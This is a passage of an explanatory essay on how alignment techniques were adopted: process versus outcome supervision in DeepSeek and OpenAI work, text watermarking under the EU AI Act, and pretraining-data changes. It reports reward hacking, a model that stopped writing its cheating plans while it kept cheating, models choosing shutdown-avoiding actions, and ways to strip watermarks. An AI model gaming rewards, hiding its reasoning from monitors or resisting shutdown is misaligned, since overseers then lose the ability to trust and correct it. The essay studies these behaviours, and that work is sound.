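2. Cross out the 6 on the top and the 6 on the bottom, which leaves 1/4.

The answer is right, but step 2 is invalid. Crossing out the 3s in 13/39 gives 1/9, when the correct answer is 1/3. Outcome supervision depends only on the final answer, so it rewards this solution in full and makes the model more likely to cross out digits next time. Process supervision marks step 1 as correct and step 2 as wrong.

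Developers can give either kind of feedback through a reward model. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines an outcome reward model as one that estimates the probability that the final answer is correct, and a process reward model as one that estimates the probability that each step is correct given the steps before it.

Researchers presented process supervision as an alignment technique because a model trained only on results may learn to get them in ways nobody would approve. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a system that subtly manipulates people to improve a metric. A person has to understand a step before approving it, so training on approved steps should keep the reasoning readable and make such tactics easier to catch.

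Uesato and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, also ran the first thorough comparison, on school word problems. A model trained by reinforcement learning on final answers got 23.5% of them wrong, and a model trained to imitate human-written solutions got 22.3% wrong. Among solutions with the right answer, 19.8% of the first model's contained a reasoning mistake, compared with 11.4% of the second's. These last figures are rough because the raters often disagreed about what counted as a mistake. Still, process supervision seemed to improve the reasoning but hardly improve the answers, so a customer who wanted only answers had little reason to pay for it.

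### What OpenAI found in 2023

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found that process supervision could improve the answers too. The study used MATH, a set of much harder competition problems. A model fine-tuned from GPT-4's base version wrote solutions with one step per line, and contractors marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, usually stopping at the first negative one. To qualify for most of the work, contractors had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. The training set contained about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

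Labels on obvious mistakes teach a reward model little, so the team mostly showed contractors solutions that reached a wrong answer but were rated highly by the current process reward model. In a simulation with smaller models, choosing solutions in roughly this way made each label as useful as about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions.

To score a whole solution, the process reward model multiplies the probabilities for its steps. If it gave step 1 of the sweets problem 0.98 and step 2 0.05, the solution would score

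0.98 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05

An outcome reward model could reasonably score the same solution near 1, because the answer is right.

For the main test, GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. Lightman and colleagues also compared the reward models with a majority vote, which takes the most common answer. They repeated the comparison on 234 questions from science and mathematics exams that were too recent to be in GPT-4's pretraining data.

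| How the solution was chosen | MATH, from 1,860 solutions | Recent exams, from 100 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Process reward model | 78.2% | 72.9% |
| Outcome reward model | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| Majority vote | 69.6% | 61.3% |

The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the type of feedback. The team therefore trained small reward models on identical solutions, which the large process reward model labeled in place of the contractors. Process supervision did better at every training set size. It did better even when the outcome labels also marked solutions wrong for reaching the right answer by bad reasoning. So the advantage came at least partly from labeling where the mistake was.

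The study had two limits that matter for commercial payoff. The team used the reward models only to choose among finished solutions and never trained the GPT-4 model against them. A product built this way would have to generate many solutions to every question, and the running costs would reduce the payoff. The process reward model's lead was also smaller with fewer solutions to choose from, so it would have been smallest at the numbers a product could afford.

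### Scoring the forecast

Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision had a negative alignment tax and that this "could lead to increased adoption". This forecast is based on payoff, and its reasoning matches an earlier argument by Leike, a co-author of the paper, that competition holds back techniques with a performance tax. OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), limited the claim about the tax to mathematics and said it was unknown how far the results would generalise.

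Because the forecast uses the word "could", it is almost impossible to get wrong. A testable version would be that, within three years, most large developers who describe their training would report rewarding individual reasoning steps in a deployed model. That had not happened by May 2026. A weaker version, that interest would grow, has come true. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) describes a large body of research on process rewards for language models, much of it prompted by the success of training on checkable answers. OpenAI's researchers were right about process supervision's advantage over outcome reward models, but so far they have been wrong about its adoption.

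A shortage of labels poorly explains why process supervision was not widely adopted, at least in mathematics. OpenAI had collected about 1.09 million labels before filtering. Assuming 10 seconds per label, that would be about 3,000 hours of work, a small expense for a company that had trained GPT-4. OpenAI then published the whole dataset to remove this barrier for others. Lightman and colleagues also reported that a process reward model can be trained in a standard language-model pipeline without changes. A developer could have repeated their experiment quite easily in 2023.

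The safety half of the forecast had less evidence behind it. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, objected that the experiments measured a gain in capability and supported the safety benefit only by analogy. The objection is fair, because picking more correct answers to competition problems doesn't test whether a model would manipulate anyone. Uesato and colleagues came closer to a safety result by counting mistakes in the reasoning that led to right answers, but those mistakes also come from school mathematics.

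### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how it rewarded the model in training. In January 2025, DeepSeek published its full method for training a similar model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) calls the first version R1-Zero. The company trained it by skipping supervised fine-tuning and applying reinforcement learning directly to its base model, using problems in mathematics, code and logic.

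For each problem the model writes 16 solutions. A program compares the final answer with the known one or, for code, runs a set of tests. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format, but the simplest case needs only a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The advantage of solution i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

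If 4 of the 16 solutions are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct solution gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about 1.7, and each incorrect one gets about −0.6. Training then uses these advantages much as PPO does. The comparison within the group replaces PPO's value function, and the checking program replaces the reward model, so a developer has two fewer networks to run.

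R1-Zero's score on AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, although nobody labelled the individual steps of its solutions. The model began to check its own work and try other approaches because doing so led to the right answer more often.

Every token in a solution gets the same advantage, so the crossed-out digits in a lucky solution to the sweets problem would get about 1.7, like the rest of the solution. Over many problems this trick fails far more often than it works, so training will discourage it. But a bad habit that seldom changes the final answer can survive, and process supervision was meant to correct this weakness.

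### DeepSeek's reasons for dropping process reward models

DeepSeek had tried process reward models early in the project and listed them among its unsuccessful attempts. It gave four reasons.

Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. OpenAI's contractors had labelled about 11 steps per solution, which were clearly separated because OpenAI had trained the model to write that way. R1-Zero could write up to 32,768 tokens on one problem, and later 65,536, often returning to earlier work. A developer can divide such text into steps in many ways, and some steps will be neither right nor wrong.

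It is also hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek thought labels from models might not be good enough and labels from people would not scale. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes process reward models' scores as often noisy.

The most serious objection was reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in its reward. DeepSeek considered this inevitable with a learned process reward model. OpenAI had been much less exposed to it, because choosing the best of 1,860 solutions doesn't train the model that wrote them. R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 solutions each, about 5.3 million in total. If a process reward model had scored them, every solution that fooled it would have trained R1-Zero to write more like it.

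Finally, a developer has to retrain the reward model as the main model changes, which takes computing and complicates the pipeline. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes process-based reward models as difficult to train and as needing much more computing to run than outcome-based ones.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests another reason, that step rewards might have stopped the model from learning to correct itself. OpenAI's scoring rule, for example, multiplies the probabilities for all the steps, so one bad step gives the whole solution a low score, even if the model corrects the mistake two lines later. A model trained on that score would learn not to write down doubtful ideas, although trying and rejecting such ideas is a large part of how reasoning models solve hard problems.

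DeepSeek acknowledged that process reward models are good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, which is consistent with OpenAI's result. But DeepSeek found that their benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning were limited compared with the extra computation they required. It published no figures for this comparison, so we can't tell how much effort went into making them work.

### Did poor fit block a real payoff?

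All four of DeepSeek's reasons are at least partly about fit, which supports the fit explanation, but two things in the same report count against it.

DeepSeek's objections about reward hacking and retraining also apply to outcome reward models, and it chose not to use either kind for reasoning tasks. But it trained reward models for general requests, where no program can check the answer. It built one for helpfulness from 66,000 pairs of answers and one for safety from 106,000 labelled answers. These caused the problems it expected, and it used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps because longer use could lead to reward hacking. So DeepSeek was willing to accept a reward model's problems when it had no simpler way to train the behavior it wanted.

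The alternative to process supervision had also changed. In 2023 OpenAI found that process supervision worked better than an outcome reward model. In 2025 DeepSeek compared it with a program that checks answers during reinforcement learning. Such a program takes almost no compute and is much harder to exploit than an outcome reward model, and training with it had already produced one of the best reasoning models in the world. DeepSeek judged that step rewards added little further improvement.

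Step rewards may still have offered some extra payoff. Liu and colleagues point out that a reward for the final answer gives no credit for the correct early steps of a solution that later goes wrong, so training wastes some of what the model got right. If step rewards could have made use of some of those steps and developers still left them out, the difficulty of fitting them into training must have been part of the reason. Most likely, a cheap alternative removed most of the payoff, and what remained was too small to justify the trouble.

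This also limits what we can learn from the case about the two explanations. Between May 2023 and September 2024, process supervision had a measured payoff in mathematics but fit only moderately well into training, so a lack of adoption in those 16 months would be some evidence for the ease-of-fit explanation. But few customers were paying for competition mathematics then, and we don't know what OpenAI was doing in private. After January 2025, process supervision fit poorly into training for checkable problems and offered little extra payoff on them, so both explanations predict that developers would not adopt it.

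### Proofs as a test

Problems that a program can't check provide a better test of why process supervision wasn't widely adopted. If the obstacle was poor fit with training, developers should have avoided judging the reasoning on these problems too. If they passed it over only because another method provided the payoff, they should have returned to it for these problems.

DeepSeek came back within a year. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, noted that a right answer doesn't guarantee right reasoning, and that many proofs have no final answer to check. Models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs and then judged them to be valid. So the team set out to reward the reasoning itself:

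1. Mathematicians scored proofs written by a model: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound one with small errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw.
2. The team trained a verifier, a model that reads a proof, lists its problems and predicts the score. Its reward for a prediction s′ when the true score was s was 1 − |s′ − s|.
3. The verifier could earn full marks by predicting the right score and inventing the problems. So mathematicians also graded its criticisms, and the team trained another model to check whether the problems it listed were real.
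4. The team trained a proof-writing model with the verifier's score as its main reward.

The proof writer also had to assess its own proof. Its reward, for output in the correct format, was

R = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of predicted score) × (quality of self-assessment)

Suppose the proof has a fatal flaw, so its score is 0. If the model admits this and describes the flaw well, it earns 0.24. If it claims that the proof is perfect, its predicted score is wrong by 1 and it earns nothing. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. The model therefore does best by finding and fixing its mistakes, and by admitting the ones it can't fix.

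This took far more work than checking answers because it needed expert labels, two extra models and repeated rounds of training. By the last two rounds, though, the models could do all the labelling. The payoff was large. Using a lot of computing power at test time, the finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

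DeepSeekMath-V2 gives one score to a whole proof, so it isn't process supervision in OpenAI's original sense. But the score depends on whether the argument is sound, so an argument like the one about the sweets would fail. DeepSeek had rejected process reward models partly because they complicated training, but it accepted a more complicated system once that was the only way to get the result it wanted. This is the best evidence in this case for the payoff explanation.

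### Cheaper labels and broader rewards

Others have tried to make step labels cheaper. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes the most common method. Starting from a given step, a model finishes the solution many times, and the step's label is the share of attempts that reach the right answer. If 6 of 8 attempts succeed, the step's label is 0.75. This method needs no human labels and makes process supervision considerably easier to fit into training.

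The method also gives up part of the alignment case for process supervision. It measures whether a step tends to lead to a right answer, which is outcome supervision at a finer scale, and nobody has approved the reasoning. Once the model has crossed out the 6s and written 1/4, nearly every continuation will end with 1/4, so the bad step gets a label close to 1. The method doesn't solve reward hacking either. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a learned judge of steps brings back the opportunities for gaming that checkable rewards had removed. It proposes checking steps with fixed programs instead, and cites work that trains step judges with formal verification tools, which can prove whether a step is valid.

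Rubric rewards have spread further in practice. A rubric lists weighted criteria for a particular request, and a model judges which ones an answer meets. For a question about a medicine, a rubric might give three points for the correct maximum dose and one for naming a source. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to search for information and write answers with citations, applies its rubrics to the final response. Rubrics thus extend outcome supervision to tasks that a simple program can't grade, but they do little to supervise the steps leading to the answer.

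### What deployed models are reported to use

DeepSeek's later models follow this division. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports using rule-based outcome rewards for reasoning and agent tasks. For general tasks, it reports using a judging model with a separate rubric for each prompt. DeepSeek also released V3.2-Speciale, an experimental variant trained with the proof data and reward method from DeepSeekMath-V2. This variant is the closest DeepSeek has come to adopting process supervision in a released model. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company kept simple checks for easily verified tasks and used rubrics for the rest, with the model in training also acting as the judge.

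MiniMax, another Chinese developer, went further with M2.5, a model for long tasks such as fixing software, released in February 2026. An agent may take 50 actions before anyone knows whether it has succeeded, and a single reward at the end gives little indication of which actions helped. MiniMax added process-level rewards that track the quality of the model's output throughout a task, and another reward for finishing sooner. MiniMax's *Forge*, an account of the training system, credits a "composite reward design" with part of the model's improvement. Monitoring quality during a task is looser than judging whether each step of an argument is valid, but it is a reported use of process rewards in a deployed model, on the long tasks where more frequent feedback helps most.

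OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish enough about their rewards to show whether they use process supervision. The missing information about OpenAI matters most, because the company had the data and the expertise, and Lightman went on to work on o1. OpenAI may have used step rewards for o1, or tried them and reached the same conclusion as DeepSeek. The evidence that the forecast failed therefore comes only from developers who describe their training, most of whom had less experience with process supervision than OpenAI did.

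Closed developers may also have a safety reason for not training on a model's reasoning. In March 2025 Bowen Baker, who had co-written *Let's Verify Step by Step*, and colleagues at OpenAI reported an experiment in which they penalised a model for writing in its reasoning that it planned to cheat. With enough of this training, the model stopped writing about cheating but continued to cheat. They advised developers not to put strong pressure on a model's reasoning, so that people and monitoring programs could keep reading it for warning signs. Rewarding valid steps in mathematics is a milder kind of pressure, but it also trains the model on how its reasoning looks to a judge. Researchers had recommended process supervision in 2022 and 2023 partly because it would keep reasoning readable, but by 2025 some of them had grounds to worry that training on the reasoning could do the opposite.

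## Text watermarking: easy to add, expected to cost users

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words that lets anyone with the key check whether the model probably wrote a passage. Developers apply it while the model is generating text, so it is a safety measure but not alignment training. OpenAI's watermark was very easy to add, but when the company reportedly surveyed ChatGPT users, nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't. Developers would therefore adopt watermarking if ease of fit matters most, and neglect it if commercial payoff does.

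OpenAI left its watermarking tool unused for about three years, then announced a watermark mainly for the European Union, where the law had begun to require one. That favours the commercial payoff explanation. Google is the exception, because it was watermarking text from its Gemini chatbot by October 2024, well before the European rule took effect.

### How a watermark works

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, a formula turns the scores into probabilities, and a sampling program picks one token at random. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, changed only this last part of the process:

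1. The program uses the previous token, and a secret key if the developer wants one, to seed a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The split looks arbitrary, but anyone with the key can reproduce it.
3. The program adds a constant, δ, to the score of every green token, then picks a token as usual.

Suppose the model has written "The weather today was cold and", and "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely to come next. If only "overcast" is green and δ is 2, its chance rises from 50% to e²/(e² + 1), or 88%. After a different word, "grey" might be green instead. A red word that starts with a 99.9% chance only falls to about 99.3%. The watermark therefore mostly affects word choice where several words would fit, and it is weak in mathematics and code, where there is often only one right choice.

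The detector doesn't need the language model. It uses the key to rebuild the lists and counts the green tokens. If each list holds half the vocabulary, a person who knows nothing about the lists will use green tokens about half the time. For a passage of T tokens, G of them green, the detector calculates

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

This is the number of standard deviations by which the green count exceeds what chance would produce.

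| Tokens | Green tokens | Expected by chance | z | Chance of a human text scoring this high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 (60%) | 100 | 2.8 | about 1 in 430 |
| 800 | 480 (60%) | 400 | 5.7 | about 1 in 130 million |
| 200 | 160 (80%) | 100 | 8.5 | less than 1 in a trillion |

The first two passages have the same share of green tokens, but the longer one gives much stronger evidence of a watermark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set their threshold at z = 4, which about 3 in 100,000 human-written texts would pass. A 200-token passage reaches it with about 128 green tokens. In their test with a small open model and δ at 2, watermarked passages of that length averaged about 160, and the detector caught 98.4%. Most of the misses were passages where the model had few plausible next words, often because it was reproducing memorised text.

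Watermarking does not change the model's weights. A developer can add the watermark to a finished model, or remove it, by changing the sampling code, without collecting data or repeating any stage of training. No other technique considered so far requires fewer changes to the training pipeline.

### What OpenAI's users said

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) traces this family of methods to a 2022 proposal by Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then at OpenAI. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had a working tool and had not released it. The article's opening, reproduced in OODA Loop's *There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT*, says the company had debated the project for roughly two years and the tool had been ready for about a year. One person told the newspaper, "It's just a matter of pressing a button."

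Slashdot's *OpenAI Grapples With Unreleased AI Detection Tool Amid Cheating Concerns* reports that the tool was 99.9% effective on substantial amounts of AI-written text. The summary doesn't define "substantial" or include how often the tool wrongly flagged human writing, so the figure is hard to compare with later ones.

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2024) quoted the survey results from the Journal's article. In April 2023 an OpenAI-commissioned survey found that people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. ChatGPT users OpenAI surveyed that month were less keen. Of these users, 69% believed the technology would lead to false accusations of using AI, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival didn't.

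This is unusually good evidence of expected payoff, because it comes from the developer's own users and dates from before the tool was ready. But people often don't do what they say they will in surveys, and using ChatGPT less doesn't mean leaving it. If that 30% used ChatGPT as much as everyone else and cut back by a third, total use would fall by 10%. If they cut back by a twentieth, it would fall by 1.5%, which might be tolerable.

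The two surveys also show why a watermark is hard to sell. It mostly benefits teachers, editors and readers, who want to know where a text came from, while some paying ChatGPT users would rather they didn't. Willison thought competition made the problem worse. Anyone determined to cheat could switch to a model without a watermark, so a company that added one would put itself at a disadvantage and stop very little cheating.

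OpenAI did not mention losing users when it responded to the story. In an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), it said that it was still considering the watermark and gave other reasons for caution:

- The watermark survived light paraphrasing but not translation or rewording by another model. A user could also ask ChatGPT to put a special character between every word and then delete the characters.
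- It might stigmatise AI as a writing aid for people who are not native English speakers.
- Even a low rate of false positives would produce many of them across a large volume of text.
- OpenAI had given priority to marking images, audio and video, which it said were widely considered riskier.

OpenAI worried that non-native speakers who had used ChatGPT for a legitimate purpose might suffer if a detector exposed them. This was both an ethical and a commercial reason to hold the tool back, since these people were customers. False accusations are a separate problem. Some detectors work without a watermark by looking for text that seems machine-written, and they can wrongly flag more of the writing of non-native speakers.

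The point about false positives is also sound, because at Kirchenbauer and colleagues' threshold, a detector that checked 100 million human-written texts would wrongly flag about 3,000.

The Journal's article and OpenAI's statement are compatible, and neither shows how much the survey influenced the decision. Both are hard to explain by ease of fitting into training, because none of the reasons in either is that a watermark is difficult to add to the model.

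### Google's test on Gemini

Google DeepMind's watermark, SynthID-Text, picks each token through a knockout tournament, which Dathathri, See and colleagues describe in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (*Nature*, 2024). The program draws a set of candidate tokens according to the model's probabilities and pairs them off. Each candidate gets a score of 0 or 1, determined by the secret key and the last few tokens. The higher score wins, and the program breaks ties at random. It then pairs the winners in further rounds, with new scores each time, until one token remains.

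One round with two equally likely words, A and B, shows why this does so little harm to the text. The program draws two candidates, with a 25% chance that both are A and a 25% chance that both are B. If A scores 1 and B scores 0, A wins unless both candidates are B, so its chance is 75%. If the scores are the other way round, A wins only if both candidates are A, so its chance is 25%. If the scores are equal, its chance is 50%. Averaged over all the possible scores, A's chance is still 50%, so the watermark favours neither word overall, although someone with the key can detect the bias at each step.

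Green lists lack this guarantee when the words are not equally likely. If A has a 90% chance and B has 10%, and each is green or red at random, a green-list watermark with δ = 2 lowers A's chance to about 83% on average, so the model would choose B more often than it would without the watermark.

To find out whether users noticed any difference, Google sent a random share of Gemini's queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one. Across about 20 million responses, the watermarked model's thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher and its thumbs-down rate 0.02% lower, differences well within what chance would produce. In a smaller test, raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions and showed no significant preference on correctness, helpfulness or three other qualities. Google then put the watermark into Gemini.

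The watermark also slowed generation very little, raising the time per token on one of Google's small open models from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds, or 0.57%. Adding it to a large product did take some engineering. Many companies speed up generation by having a small model draft several tokens for the large model to check, and Dathathri and colleagues had to work out how to watermark text produced that way. That work involved the software that runs the model and required no change to training.

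Google's result and OpenAI's survey are compatible because they measured different things. Thumbs-up ratings show whether an answer seems worse. OpenAI's users were reacting to the risk that someone would find out they had used ChatGPT. Better sampling can't remove that risk, and a more reliable watermark, if anything, increases it. A student could give every watermarked answer a thumbs-up and still switch chatbots after learning that the university had a detector.

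### Why Google went ahead

For about two years, Google watermarked its chatbot's text while its main rival did not, which was the situation OpenAI had asked its users to imagine. As late as the first half of 2026, a commentator writing as mvidmar described Google as the only operator in the world with text watermarking in production. Google must have expected to lose fewer users than OpenAI did, expected the loss to hurt it less, or wanted the watermark enough to accept the loss.

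Google could reasonably have expected to lose fewer users. Its live test had found no drop in ratings, and people who have never heard of an invisible watermark are unlikely to leave because of it. But Dathathri and colleagues don't report whether anyone stopped using Gemini, so we can't tell whether that expectation was correct.

Market position probably mattered as well. ChatGPT was OpenAI's main product and the market leader, while Google made most of its money from advertising and could lose some chatbot users with less harm to its business. But market position could also have made Google more reluctant to watermark, since it was trying to catch up with ChatGPT and had good reason not to drive people away from Gemini.

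In the summer of 2023, Google and OpenAI made the same voluntary commitment to the White House to develop ways of showing users when content is AI-generated, such as watermarking, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. But Google added text watermarking to an established programme, while OpenAI chose to deal with images and sound first. Google has used SynthID on text, images, audio and video, and mvidmar puts the total at over 10 billion marked items.

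The most likely explanation is that Google wanted watermarking to become a standard and had less to lose if users disliked it. This is a guess, since Google has published no survey like OpenAI's. The watermark was easy to add, which made Google's decision easier, but that can't explain why OpenAI, which could also add one easily, made the opposite choice. It also can't explain why other large developers waited, since Google had published the method and, as InfoQ (2026) reports, released code for it.

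### Europe's duty to mark AI text

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act changed developers' incentives by requiring companies that provide generative AI to mark its output, including text, in a machine-readable way. The rules apply from 2 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* (2026). Models launched before then have a transition period.

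The Act doesn't prescribe one technique. In May the European Commission (2026) published a study that assessed methods for marking text by how well they identify AI writing, survive editing, resist forgery and work across companies. It found them promising, with reservations. In June the Commission published a code of practice, which WSGR Data Advisor (2026) describes as a voluntary set of measures for companies covered by the rules. Companies that don't sign the code must still mark AI text by law. The Commission published guidelines on AI transparency in July, according to DLA Piper (2026).

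Anthropic signed the code in July, as one of about 190 signatories that included several other major developers. On 14 August it said that future Claude models would carry a version of SynthID-Text to comply with the AI Act, and promised to add the watermark to older models too. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) found that Anthropic still listed two of the older models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5, as unmarked on 23 September but listed both as marked by 8 November. Within about three months of its announcement, Anthropic had therefore watermarked models it had already trained and sold.

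Some customers objected. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) calls it unacceptable for a writing tool to give up any clarity or quality to hide clues about where a text came from. Anthropic answered that its own tests had found no effect on content, creativity or readability. One blogger's anger is weak evidence about sales, but it shows that a watermark can put off people who have no wish to cheat.

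OpenAI moved more slowly. In June it announced its support for the code in *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026), but in August an OpenAI help page still described marking text as a goal. On 5 October it published *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026), which introduced its watermark as a response to the AI Act. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI planned to add the watermark, called textGrain, to eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU over the following weeks. API customers anywhere could switch it on, but it would be off by default.

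textGrain has much the same weaknesses that OpenAI had given as reasons for caution in 2024. With the detector set to flag 1% of unmarked texts by mistake, it finds the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones. It does substantially worse on mathematics, and as Rijo's title says, detection drops to 17% once a quarter of the words have changed. At a 1% error rate, a university that checked 10,000 essays written without AI would wrongly flag about 100. So these weaknesses can justify delay, but they did not make a watermark impossible to launch once the law required one.

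OpenAI has limited the detector to approved researchers and expert organisations, citing the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. The restriction also prevents much of what users feared in 2023, because an ordinary teacher can't use the detector to check an essay.

Anthropic and OpenAI were responding to the same law, but they applied their watermarks in different places. Anthropic applied its watermark worldwide because it had no durable way to limit it by region, so ease of implementation helps explain how far it spread. OpenAI made its watermark a default only in Europe, although the same sampling code would work anywhere. It said that starting in one region would let it learn from use and feedback. The payoff explanation also predicts this choice. ChatGPT's users had said they would use it less if a rival had no watermark, and in Europe every rival now has the same duty to mark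 its text, while competitors elsewhere can still offer unmarked text.

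## Changes to training text: pretraining data and inoculation prompting

Some alignment techniques change only the text a model learns from and leave the training code almost unchanged. In pretraining, a developer can label or remove harmful material, or add documents about AI systems that behave well. In later training, a developer can use inoculation prompting, which means telling the model that an unwanted behaviour is allowed, so that learning it affects the model's behaviour elsewhere less.

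Customers would hardly notice these changes to training text, so the payoff explanation predicts little adoption. The ease-of-fit explanation seems to predict wide adoption, because the techniques need very little code. But a developer can only fully test a change to pretraining by paying for another pretraining run. If that cost matters more than the amount of code, developers should have adopted inoculation prompting and mostly left pretraining data unchanged.

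Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each report using at least one of the pretraining techniques or a similar one, while the evidence that anyone uses inoculation prompting in a deployed model is second-hand. This modestly favours ease of fit over commercial payoff as the explanation for adoption, although worry about misuse could explain much of the pattern. The cost of testing changes to pretraining seems to have made developers cautious about how they make them, but not to have stopped them.

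### Labelling text during pretraining

A base model learns to imitate whatever it reads, including insults and other people's phone numbers, and developers usually train the model not to do this afterwards. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested whether it works better to include human preferences from the start. They trained small models, with 124 million parameters, on 3.3 billion tokens and used automatic scoring programs instead of human raters.

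Conditional training worked best overall of the five methods compared. The developer puts a marker in front of every training sentence, using one marker for sentences that score well and another for the rest. The model still learns from the bad sentences, but it learns to predict them only after the bad marker. When the model is in use, the developer starts its output with the good marker.

The average toxicity score of the model's output fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011, a factor of about 13. The model was also slightly better than an ordinary one at guessing the last word of a passage. But in a separate experiment on Python code, conditional training made the model worse at solving programming problems. Deleting the bad text also made the output cleaner, but it harmed general ability more on two of the three tasks.

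Korbak and colleagues also tried adding the markers only for the second half of pretraining. That model scored 0.0018 for leaked personal information, where lower is better, compared with 0.0013 for a model that had the markers throughout. They left reinforcement learning out of the comparison because they couldn't get it to compete with supervised fine-tuning. The result supports starting early, but without that comparison it doesn't show that labelling pretraining text beats RLHF.

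### Removing dangerous knowledge

Labelling leaves harmful knowledge in the model, where a determined user may still extract it, while filtering is meant to stop the model from learning it. This difference matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because a little fine-tuning can undo their refusal training.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering on knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without a filter:

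1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from about 24,000 documents on hazardous biology.
2. A program searched the training data for those terms and kept any document with fewer than two of them. About 92% of pretraining documents passed.
3. The strict filter removed all the others. A milder version had a small classifier recheck the flagged documents from midtraining, and it kept about half of them.

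The filtered models did no better than chance on hazardous biology questions when the team tested them without showing a list of possible answers. To simulate an attack, the team then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, which took about 17 hours on two GPUs. The filtered models still resisted learning the material after 10,000 steps, over ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining.

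O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models. But the models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, so a model that can search the web could find and use what the filter removed.

Anthropic ran a similar experiment, which Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. On multiple-choice questions related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, filtering lowered a model's accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of what the model knew beyond chance:

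(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

Scores for prose, code and general knowledge did not fall significantly. A third is much less than O'Brien and colleagues achieved, but the two teams used different models, data and tests.

In both experiments, the performance loss was close to zero. The direct benefit to customers was also close to zero, since few of them want a model that knows less, and a few biologists would be worse off.

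### Adding documents about well-behaved AI

The web contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or resist being shut down. A model trained on them may learn to act the same way as an AI assistant. Early evidence for this came from Anthropic, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, where Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed whether Claude tends to cheat but contained no examples of cheating. This training could raise or lower the rate of cheating.

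Tice and colleagues tested the idea in pretraining. They compared four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model that differed only in their training text about AI. For two versions, about 1% of the text consisted of synthetic documents, such as invented news reports, research papers and stories, in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice. The researchers then gave each model a similar choice between two actions, where the misaligned action would help the AI achieve something such as avoiding shutdown.

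| What the model read about AI | Chose the misaligned action | Same, on questions with no matching synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Even after the same later training (SFT and DPO), and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with added good examples. These models were too small to act as agents, so the test measures which action they choose in hypothetical situations.

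With the documents spread throughout training, scores fell from 66% to 55% on everyday physical reasoning and from 85% to 74% on easy science questions, but did not fall on instruction following. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

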